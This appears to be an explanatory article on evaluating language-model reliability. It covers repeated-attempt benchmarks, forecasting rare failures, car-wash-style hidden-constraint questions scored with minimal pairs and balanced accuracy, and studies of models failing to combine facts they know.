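In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around pass^k. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools.

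The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. But when a family of four prompts counted as correct only if the model got every prompt right on all four attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
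| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Scores inevitably drop when a single mistake in 16 attempts counts as failure. If the top five models' mistakes had been scattered at random, their average would have been about 60%, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scores only 0.4 points higher when one success in four attempts is enough than when all four must succeed, so nearly all its failures recur. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna often fails a prompt on some attempts and passes it on others. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts.

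Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, its family score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

Failing on one prompt also only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few failures. This pattern differs from the mortgage test, perhaps because a false belief about wire transfers carries over to new documents, while misreading a picture depends on that picture. An evaluator who tests only one version of a question could easily miss a failure that appears on another.

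These percentages are probably higher than everyday failure rates, because the team kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it at least once in four attempts, and it selected the variants in a similar way. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so their failures did not affect which questions were selected.

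### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size will probably not contain one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures by estimating the probability p that the model fails on each question in a test. The model will usually pass a question with p = 1% on a single attempt, but such a question suggests that a larger set would contain some that the model fails more often.

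The method extrapolates from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 typically has a failure probability, p, of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in questions reduces −ln p by the same proportion. It would reach 3.1 for 10,000 questions and 2.0 for 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. In practice, the team converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and extends a straight line through the ten highest scores.

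They tested this on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings, including tests with only 100 requests, that share fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts are useful as an early warning, but the true value could easily be 10% when the forecast is 1%. The probability of one specific sentence is quick to compute, but when an answer could take many forms, the team had to sample each request 100 times or more, which can take a lot of computation.

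Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions and later questions come from the same population, and they did not test what happens otherwise. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even when this assumption holds. Suppose one river forecast in 1,000 involves an ice jam, and the model handles ice jams badly. A test of 100 forecasts has a 90% chance of containing no ice jams, but an office that processes 10,000 forecasts will meet about ten. If the test contains none, the line through its highest scores describes only ordinary forecasts, and the prediction for the worst case will be too low.

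Schwarzer and Niekum examined eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic. For every model, the method underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

To address this, they retrain the model to make its risks easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model when the small test gives a bad forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password, and 14 in a simulated maze with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. However, the models were small, and the new inputs were of the same kinds as the training inputs.

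## Correct answers that do not show the judgement was made

A model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, without making the judgement the evaluator wants to test. It may then fail on another case where the same shortcut gives a wrong answer.

### A question about a car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

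The software company Opper then put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 models answered correctly on a single attempt. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. The usual reasons given for the wrong answer were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

The models probably had the relevant fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained in four of its ten attempts that the car needs to be at the car wash, and recommended walking in the other six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

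In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that surround an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with distracting numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. In some of the failures, a model noticed the problem and went along with the plan anyway. The team took such cases from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact alone, and each got more than 90% right. This doesn't show that models also know the fact in failures where they never mention it. The team selected questions that a strong model had failed, so the 54.8% isn't an everyday success rate.

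The difficulty is in letting one fact overrule another. The short distance is a good reason to walk, but it doesn't matter if the car has to come along. Similarly, in the flood example, the model that answered 13:00 had the time when the road would flood, but did not use it in place of the later time when the river tops its bank.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting correct answers to many such questions is a misleading way to measure this ability. A model may answer "drive" because it noticed that the car must be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions.

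In Opper's test, Perplexity's Sonar model first gave the right answer, "drive", for a wrong reason. Its reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten repeats, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk".

A second question can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the user instead wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The car can now stay at home, so a model that responds to the constraint should switch to "walk", while one that tends to answer "drive" regardless will not switch. These are paired questions, which differ in one fact that changes the correct answer.

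The flood office could do the same by asking about a road on high ground that stays dry. People then have until 18:00 to get out, and the correct answer changes from 11:00 to 13:00. A model that has only learned to allow two spare hours would answer 11:00 both times. On the dry road, this error is safe because people leave early. But if the road floods at 15:00, people must start leaving by 10:00, and the same model would still answer 11:00, an hour too late.

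Linguistic benchmarks have long used this method in the form of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is acceptable. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually to change the correct answer. A model that relies on a shortcut will often miss the change. Li and colleagues apply the idea to constraints that the question never states.

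### How to score a pair

Let a be the probability that the model chooses the constrained option ("drive") when the constraint applies, and r the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint is gone. The usual one-sided accuracy is a. Selectivity S measures how much the answer changes within the pair:

S = a − r

It is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for any model that ignores the constraint, including one that always says "drive". Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two versions:

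BA = (a + (1 − r)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always says "drive" has a one-sided accuracy of 100% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Subtracting one from the other shows how far the one-sided figure overstates the paired result:

a − BA = a − (a + 1 − r) / 2 = (r − (1 − a)) / 2

Here r is the over-application rate, meaning how often the model applies a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − a is how often it misses one that is there. One-sided accuracy therefore overstates the model's performance whenever the model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them.

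For Claude Opus 4.6, Li and colleagues measured a = 1.00 and r = 0.184. Its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.816) / 2 = 0.908, so its one-sided accuracy overstates it by r/2 = 0.092. The model ranked first of ten on one-sided accuracy and fourth on balanced accuracy.

Both measures weight the two errors equally, which won't suit every user. An office that fears a late evacuation far more than an early one should look at a and r separately, but it still needs both numbers to know whether the model is responding to the road.

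### What happens when the distance changes

Li and colleagues first studied the car-wash question in seven open-weight models, where they could read off the exact probabilities of the two answers. They used the score

s = ln(P(walk) / P(drive))

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the constraint decided the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance.

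For every model, the score fell with distance much as it did for coffee, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve. For OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b at 10 metres, s was 4.6 for coffee and 2.7 for the car wash, so the odds in favour of walking dropped from about 100:1 to about 15:1, still far too high for a task that requires the car.

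When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking on all six phrasings of the question. They switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so an evaluator who had placed the car wash 5 kilometres away would have seen seven correct answers.

The exception at 100 metres was gpt-oss-120b, which preferred driving on every phrasing. But it only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (s = 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1), so the usual downward shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". In Opper's test, where models had to give reasons, the same model answered correctly only once in ten attempts.

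The probabilities came from the first answer word, before the model had written any reasoning. They therefore describe a model's initial inclination, which a reasoning model may correct before answering.

### From one question to many

To see how widespread the problem is, the team wrote 500 prompts and ran each one ten times on each of 14 models, which gave free-form answers. A hidden constraint appeared in 142 of the prompts. Some constraints required an object to be present, as in the car wash example. Others concerned what a tool can do, whether a precondition holds, what a service offers, or a necessary step or opening time.

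The models averaged 84.2% on the prompts with a constraint. They scored lowest, at 61.5%, when the constraint was that an object had to be present, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the misleading cue, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the cue got weaker.

Another 141 prompts were rewrites that removed the constraint, and average accuracy on them was lower, at 73.9%. This suggests some correct answers on the first set came from a general preference for caution. But the rewrites often changed more than the constraint. The gift-card version, for example, also replaced a road trip with a friend's birthday. Only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs, so the team built a stricter test.

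### CORE-100

The stricter test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs whose versions differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can carry.

The team started with 141 candidates. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and were reasonably confident. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The team set this procedure before querying any model, but later relaxed the requirement for natural wording because almost nothing would have passed otherwise.

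The checks exposed faulty questions. One wrongly assumed that household bleach cannot chlorinate a pool. The team also excluded some medical scenarios because the constraint was debatable. If such questions had stayed in, a model could have lost points for giving a more accurate answer than the expected one.

Using language models for this validation would save money, but it can bias the test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found this effect on pairs of sentences that test grammar. If the validating models share the preferences of the models under test, they will tend to discard the items those models get wrong.

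In July 2026 the team gave CORE-100 to ten models, seven times per version, with two options to choose from. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Correct with constraint | Over-application without it | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 90.8 |
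| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 93.3 |

One-sided accuracy was 4 to 11 percentage points higher than the balanced result for all ten models, and chance does not explain the difference for any of them. The order of the top models is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.6 led on one-sided accuracy by less than a point and the top four models' confidence intervals for selectivity overlap.

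The failures were also consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 over-applied the constraint on 19 of the 100 pairs, usually choosing the constrained option in both versions, and did not usually miss the constraint on any pair. Llama 4 Scout over-applied it on 39 pairs and missed it on 19. Two models with the same balanced accuracy could therefore need opposite corrections.

Questions about objects that have to be present remained the hardest. With the constraint, the ten models averaged 73% accuracy on these questions and at least 92% on every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question about objects that have to be present correctly.

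Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the test pairs were chosen using the same ratings, and pairs on which people disagreed were left out.

### Fixes and graders that look better than they are

Several teams have tried to solve the problem by changing the prompt. Wu and colleagues told models to check first whether a task was feasible, which helped two models avoid substantially more of the traps. But every question in their test contained a trap, so a model that started objecting to everything would have improved just as much.

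Li and colleagues tested four models on CORE-100 with instructions to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction improved selectivity by an amount that chance could not easily explain, raising DeepSeek R1's by 0.04. Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy with the constraint but increased its over-application by about 5 points.

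A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, had a much worse effect on DeepSeek R1. Its over-application rose by 31 points while its accuracy with the constraint hardly changed, so a test that only included problems with the constraint would have made the instruction look harmless.

A total over prompts with and without a constraint can also mislead. On the earlier set of 500 prompts, the instruction to list conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten attempts from 51% to 58%. But the gain came from prompts without a constraint, and on prompts with one the share fell from 67% to 57%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, which supports using the instruction, but the improvement did not carry over to CORE-100. The reason is unclear because the two tests differ in their format, grading and pairs.

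Prompts that work alone may also fail in a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with one structured prompt. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one longer prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

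Graders can make the opposite mistake and penalise correct answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, all 480 grades were right. When the instructions also described the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. An evaluator who gave the grader the same notes for both versions of a question would conclude that a model severely over-applied the constraint even if it never did. Separate notes for each version avoid this, as does a forced choice that a simple program can score.

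### Changing the numbers

Paired questions differ in a fact that should reverse the decision. Another approach changes only the numbers in a problem, so that the correct answer should follow a known formula.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They tested each model at least 30 times on each of four versions with different small numbers. An older version of GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, although both require the same reasoning.

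The team also tested each operation separately. It asked, about the same family, how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models consistently answered these correctly, whatever the numbers were. They could read the sentence, understand the family and add one, so weak arithmetic or language doesn't explain their failures on the original puzzle.

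Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their results also varied a lot with the numbers in the puzzle. These models are old, and current ones may well solve the puzzle every time. Even that would be weak evidence that they had made the judgement, because training on the puzzle can produce the same result. A small Llama model went from zero to strong results on all the versions after the team fine-tuned it on problems of this type.

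An evaluator can guard against correct answers that don't show the judgement was made by retelling the problem in a new setting. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) did this with well-known probability puzzles. Models were almost perfect on the familiar versions but much worse when a different story disguised the same structure. They averaged 96% accuracy on standard exercises and 59% on a set of counterintuitive problems.

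### Trick questions, forced choices and newer models

Some people dismiss the car-wash question as a trick. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says it is little wonder that a model misses the point of an intentionally murky question. In *BrainBench*, a set of 100 brainteasers, Tang (2026) replies that any adult answers such questions without effort. That claim is too strong, since 28.5% of people got the car-wash question wrong when Opper had 10,000 of them choose between the two options.

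Paired questions answer much of the objection, since half of them have no trick. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days. Nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. For 100 people the figures were 50.5% and 80.5%.

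The models often invented a clever explanation when a plain one was enough. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. None of the models used extended reasoning in this experiment, so reasoning models might do better.

The forced choice is a more reasonable concern, because in conversation a model could answer that walking is fine unless the car needs to come too. But the 500-prompt test allowed free answers, and missing objects were the hardest kind of constraint there as well. The evidence on over-application is weaker, because the careful measurement comes from CORE-100, where models had to pick one option. The constraint-free versions also read a little less naturally than the others, which might have led some models to answer as if there were a catch.

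IBM's Chris Hay says that among newer models, the failures typically come from small ones or ones with reasoning switched off. More reasoning seems to help, but the gain can be small. It added about three points for each of the two models that Tang tested both ways, and it lowered scores in some categories. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers, still over-applied constraints 12% of the time on CORE-100.

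Results on the original question are now hard to interpret because the question and its answer are widely available online, and a model that has memorised "drive" will pass. In a later single run, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 still chose walking and Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving. Li and colleagues collected their results before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Those models may miss fewer constraints, since the best models in July already missed very few, but it is less clear that they apply fewer constraints where none are needed. An evaluator would need new question pairs to test whether a model can also recognise when walking is the right answer.

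## When every step is right and the whole is wrong

The model that tells the town to start leaving by 13:00 can state all three facts that show this is too late. Researchers began measuring this kind of failure in 2022, mostly with questions that require combining two or more facts. A failure to combine facts is hard to prove, because unreliable steps or a badly graded answer can look the same.

### The compositionality gap

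In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. Each question needed two facts, and the team also asked for each fact separately. The models often gave both facts correctly but got the combined question wrong, a failure the team called the compositionality gap.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement with newer models and 18 kinds of task. In one task, the model sees a book title and has to give the author's year of birth. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, it needs the author, John Boyne, and then the year, 1971. The gap is the share of combined questions that the model gets wrong, among those where it gets both parts right:

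gap = (both parts right, whole wrong) / (both parts right)

A model that doesn't know who wrote the book has a knowledge problem, so that question drops out of the calculation.

Papers use different denominators to measure this gap, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a model gets both parts right on 80 of 100 questions, but gets the whole wrong on 8 of those 80. On the other 20 questions, it gets the whole wrong 12 times and right 8 times, perhaps by guessing. The gap is 8/80, or 10%, but the same eight failures are 8/20, or 40%, of all the wrong answers. Comparing the two accuracies would show no gap, since the model gets both parts right on 80 questions and the whole right on 80.

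Khandelwal and Pavlick found a large gap in the models they made answer immediately. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, how often this model got the parts right did not correlate with how often it also got the whole right. The gap shrank with model size, from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but the improvement levelled off among the largest models.

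Reasoning models had smaller gaps. On four of the tasks, the gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) put the two facts in separate documents, sometimes in different languages. One question is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says she was chief of protocol. The team removed questions that the models could answer from just one document.

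The paper reports that in "up to 18%" of the wrong answers from Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the model had answered both sub-questions correctly but failed to combine them. The 40% in the example above is also a share of wrong answers. The 18% figure comes from tests entirely in Chinese. When the documents were in mixed languages, the share was 5% to 11%. Mixing languages lowered the model's scores overall, but failures to combine correct answers explain little of that drop.

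Conversely, in the mixed-language tests with Chinese questions, the model got the first sub-question wrong in about a third of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a possible reason by looking inside the small Llama model. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, they could detect the English opposite along the way. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director. A model may therefore answer the whole question without first working out the parts, so testing the parts alone can overestimate or underestimate how well it answers whole questions.

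### Errors that build up over many steps

A low score on long problems does not by itself show that a model has trouble combining results. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all five right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). If the model scored 70% on such problems, errors in individual steps would account for only about 10 of the 30 percentage points it lost, and the other 20 would need another explanation.

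Even then, the steps may be harder within the full problem, where the model has to work out which steps it needs. The evaluator can check this by supplying verified answers to the steps. If the model still fails, errors in those steps can't be the reason.

Questions about family relationships show how errors can build up. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) gave models short stories about families and asked how two of the people were related. To answer, a model has to follow a chain of relationships, such as from a person to their father to his sister, who is the person's aunt. GPT-5.4 was right 89% of the time on chains with two or three links, but only 60% of the time on chains with eight to ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 87% to 57%.

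A constant error rate explains the drop in accuracy as well as a growing difficulty with putting everything together does. Each link after the first adds one combination. If GPT-5.4 gets each combination right 93.5% of the time, its accuracy at the middle of each range of lengths should be about 90%, 79%, 69% and 58%, from the shortest chains to the longest. The measured figures were 89%, 78%, 68% and 60%.

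Chen and Ma also traced the errors to individual steps. Three quarters of GPT-5.4's errors came from failing to reverse a relationship. For instance, the model might have to infer from "Mildred is Gerald's daughter" that Gerald is Mildred's father. When a program corrected such steps and let the model continue, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the longest chains rose from 60% to 75%.

University science problems show a similar pattern. For *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 449 problems from real courses and studied the ones that Google's Gemini 3 Flash got wrong. They split the instructors' solutions into steps, averaging about 11 for the text-only problems. When the model had the correct answers to all the earlier steps, it got the next one right about 80% to 90% of the time.

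At that rate, it would get all 11 steps right between 9% and 31% of the time, so errors on single steps are enough to explain most of the failures. The team also gave the model some of the intermediate questions, with or without their answers. The answers helped much more than the questions alone, and a single answer could help nearly as much as a long list of questions. If the model's main problem had been combining correct results, supplying those results would have helped less.

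### Giving the model more and more help

In September 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, introduced a test that separates these causes more systematically. Their method, OracleLadder, gives a model increasing amounts of help with a math problem and records how much it needs. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 reads the problem and its solution and writes a roadmap, which is a list of intermediate goals called milestones. Each milestone has an answer that a program can check. The last step, which turns the milestones into the final answer, stays hidden.
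2. The model under test tries each milestone alone, eight times. It passes this part if it solves every milestone at least once.
3. The model tries the full problem eight times without help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and the correct answer to every milestone. One correct attempt out of eight counts as a solution.

In the flood example, the roadmap would tell the model to work out when the river tops its bank, how much earlier the road floods, and how long the evacuation takes. The highest level of help would add the answers: 18:00, two hours and five hours. If the model still answered 13:00 every time, it would be failing to combine those answers correctly.

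Any extra text might help a model by prompting it to work more carefully, so the team added three control conditions. One used a roadmap from a different problem, another gave general advice on breaking problems into steps, and the third paired the right roadmap with wrong answers. The results for one of the tested models, on 354 problems, were:

| Help with the full problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
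| None | 96 |
| Roadmap from another problem | 78 |
| General advice | 96 |
| Right roadmap | 123 |
| Right roadmap, wrong answers | 119 |
| Right roadmap, right answers | 140 |

The right roadmap helped but the substitutes did not, so the roadmap's content matters. The value of the answers is less clear, because for three of the six models, including the two strongest, the right answers did not help significantly more than the wrong ones. These models may have worked out the milestones again for themselves.

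Problems that the model solves without help need no diagnosis. OracleLadder sorts the rest into five categories:

| Category | Milestones alone | Help that solves the full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap gap | All solved | Roadmap |
| Milestone-execution gap | All solved | Roadmap and answers |
| Composition gap | All solved | None of the three levels |
| Missing-milestone gap | At least one unsolved | Roadmap, with or without answers |
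| Capability gap | At least one unsolved | None of the three levels |

The composition gap here is stricter than the compositionality gap of 2022, because the model has to fail even with the answers to the parts in front of it. It was the largest of the five categories for every model, with 33% to 48% of the 354 problems. The numbers of problems for four of the models were:

| Model | Solved without help | Roadmap | Milestone execution | Composition | Missing milestone | Capability |
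|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 33 | 14 | 118 | 6 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 25 | 6 | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 42 | 23 | 171 | 11 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 38 | 21 | 171 | 15 | 57 |

### How many of these are real failures to combine

Some problems are in the composition category only because the grading program failed to parse a correct answer or the reference answer was wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review every problem in the category, and it flagged 22% to 29% of them, depending on the model tested. Without the flagged problems, the category still covers 24% to 37% of the 354 problems.

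An incomplete roadmap is a second source of false positives. Suppose the roadmap for the flood example included the time when the river tops its bank and the length of the evacuation, but left out the road. A model that subtracted five hours from 18:00 would combine everything on the roadmap correctly and still get the wrong answer, 13:00.

Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that one model had failed to solve at every level of help. They judged that 50 had incomplete roadmaps, 26 had faulty reference answers and only 18 were genuine failures to combine correct steps. The other six were too hard for the model or had a milestone that made no sense on its own. The two researchers agreed only moderately, and better roadmaps did not always lead to a solution. By the team's most pessimistic count, 74 of the 100 could involve trouble combining steps.

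If the 18% holds for all the problems this model never solved, genuine failures to combine make up about 10% of the 354 problems, far below the 47% that the composition category shows for the same model.

Even some of the 18 failures may have been bad luck. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing eight times in a row. When the team reran the test on these 18 problems, the same model solved 11 of them with at least one level of help. A different model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, solved 16 of the 18 at least once when it had all the milestone answers.

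One of the remaining two is the clearest case in the study. Qwen3-8B solved each of the two milestones in all eight attempts. It then received both answers along with the full problem and failed all eight attempts. gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six of eight attempts with the same roadmap and answers, so the information was sufficient. This shows that a model can fail to combine results that it can reliably produce, but we can't tell from one problem how often this happens.

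### Why the percentages don't apply to current frontier models

The team chose the 354 problems because one model had already shown the pattern on them. From an initial 2,000 problems, GPT-5.4 produced valid roadmaps for 1,024, and Qwen3-8B-Base then tried those. The team kept the 731 problems where Qwen3-8B-Base failed the full problem eight times but solved every milestone at least once, then narrowed these to the 354 with at least two milestones. The set is useful for comparing how models fail, but its failure rate is bound to be much higher than that of ordinary math problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 28% of its unaided attempts right on this set and 85% on a set of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark.

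A problem's category also depends on how finely the roadmap divides the problem. When another model wrote new roadmaps for 39 of the problems, the new roadmaps had about seven milestones each instead of two. gpt-oss-20b had solved every milestone for 35 of these problems under the original roadmaps, but did so for only 2 under the new ones. All 12 problems in its composition category moved to other categories, although 11 of them remained unsolved.

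The category was nearly empty on other benchmarks. Qwen3-8B had one such problem among 38 from the AIME mathematics competition and none among 35 from MATH500, a selection of MATH problems. The roadmaps for these benchmarks were longer, and the model rarely solved every milestone. In a small trial with 10 programming problems, it solved 1 without help, 6 with a plan, and all 10 when it also received working code for the parts.

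The more robust finding is that a good roadmap helps. Qwen3-8B solved 17 of the 38 AIME problems with the right roadmap, 5 with either substitute, and 2 without help. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in identifying which sub-judgements the problem needs, as when the models in the car-wash test had to notice that the car mattered.

The six models are also weak by current standards. Three are versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the strongest two, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025. The results show that combination errors exist and how to look for them, but they do not give a failure rate for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

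### Knowing the facts reliably

A model that gets a fact right once may get it wrong when the wording changes. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied two checks before testing whether models could combine facts. The model had to answer several phrasings of each factual question correctly, and it had to answer each sub-question correctly on its own. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check failed the rephrasing check, though an ordinary test would have treated those facts as known.

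Their 390 questions are about historical dates. One asks the model to put four events in order: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. The team tested open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

Three of the models did about equally well on the individual facts, with 88% to 90% of their answers stable and correct. But when they had to compare just two events more than 50 years apart, they failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that had passed both checks. These percentages are based on only 17 to 25 questions per model, so the difference between 0% and 12% may well be due to chance, but the difference between 0% and 47% is too large for chance to explain.

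The models failed more often when there were more events. With six facts, all four models that knew enough to take part failed at least two thirds of the time. Some of these failures probably come from errors building up, as in the family stories, since the checks cover the facts but not the comparisons between them. Putting eight events in order takes at least seven comparisons. If a model got each one right 90% of the time, it would get the whole order right less than half the time.

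The researchers also read all 251 apparent failures and found that 70 (27.9%) came from formatting or scoring, with the model's reasoning largely correct. The other 181 included cases where models mixed up the boundaries of a period or lost track of a date they had already found. Both this study and OracleLadder attribute roughly a quarter of the apparent combination errors to grading. An evaluator who finds such errors should read the answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

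The instructions had also limited the models to four short sentences of reasoning. With its reasoning mode turned on, Qwen3-8B corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures. Its failure rate on questions with eight facts fell from 92% to 23%, though only a handful of those questions passed the checks. For most of the questions it had failed earlier, the model could combine the facts if it had space to write them down and compare them.

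### Whether the gap is closing

There is a good case that the gap is largely closing for problems whose answers a program can check. Reasoning models have smaller gaps than the models they were built from, and developers can train them by rewarding correct final answers. This rewards a model only if it combines the parts correctly, even if nobody has written down how.

Yu and colleagues tested this kind of training on a small Qwen model, rewarding it for correct answers to questions with two and four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions that passed both checks fell from 70% to 25%, while its knowledge of the facts barely changed. Training the same model to imitate written reasoning raised the failure rate to 77%, so rewarding correct answers seems to teach something that imitation does not.

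However, the improvement carried over poorly to longer questions. A model that trained more heavily on questions with up to six facts still failed 72% of the time on questions with eight. When the training included eight-fact questions, the failure rate fell to 36%. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) had reported a similar limit. Small models learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to solve polynomial equations, but did much worse when they had to use the first result in the second task. A specialist office may need a combination that developers did not think to include in training.

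More reasoning can also introduce errors. Dziri found that in about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses, the model had reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. An evaluator who sees only the final answer could mistake this for a failure to combine correct judgements.

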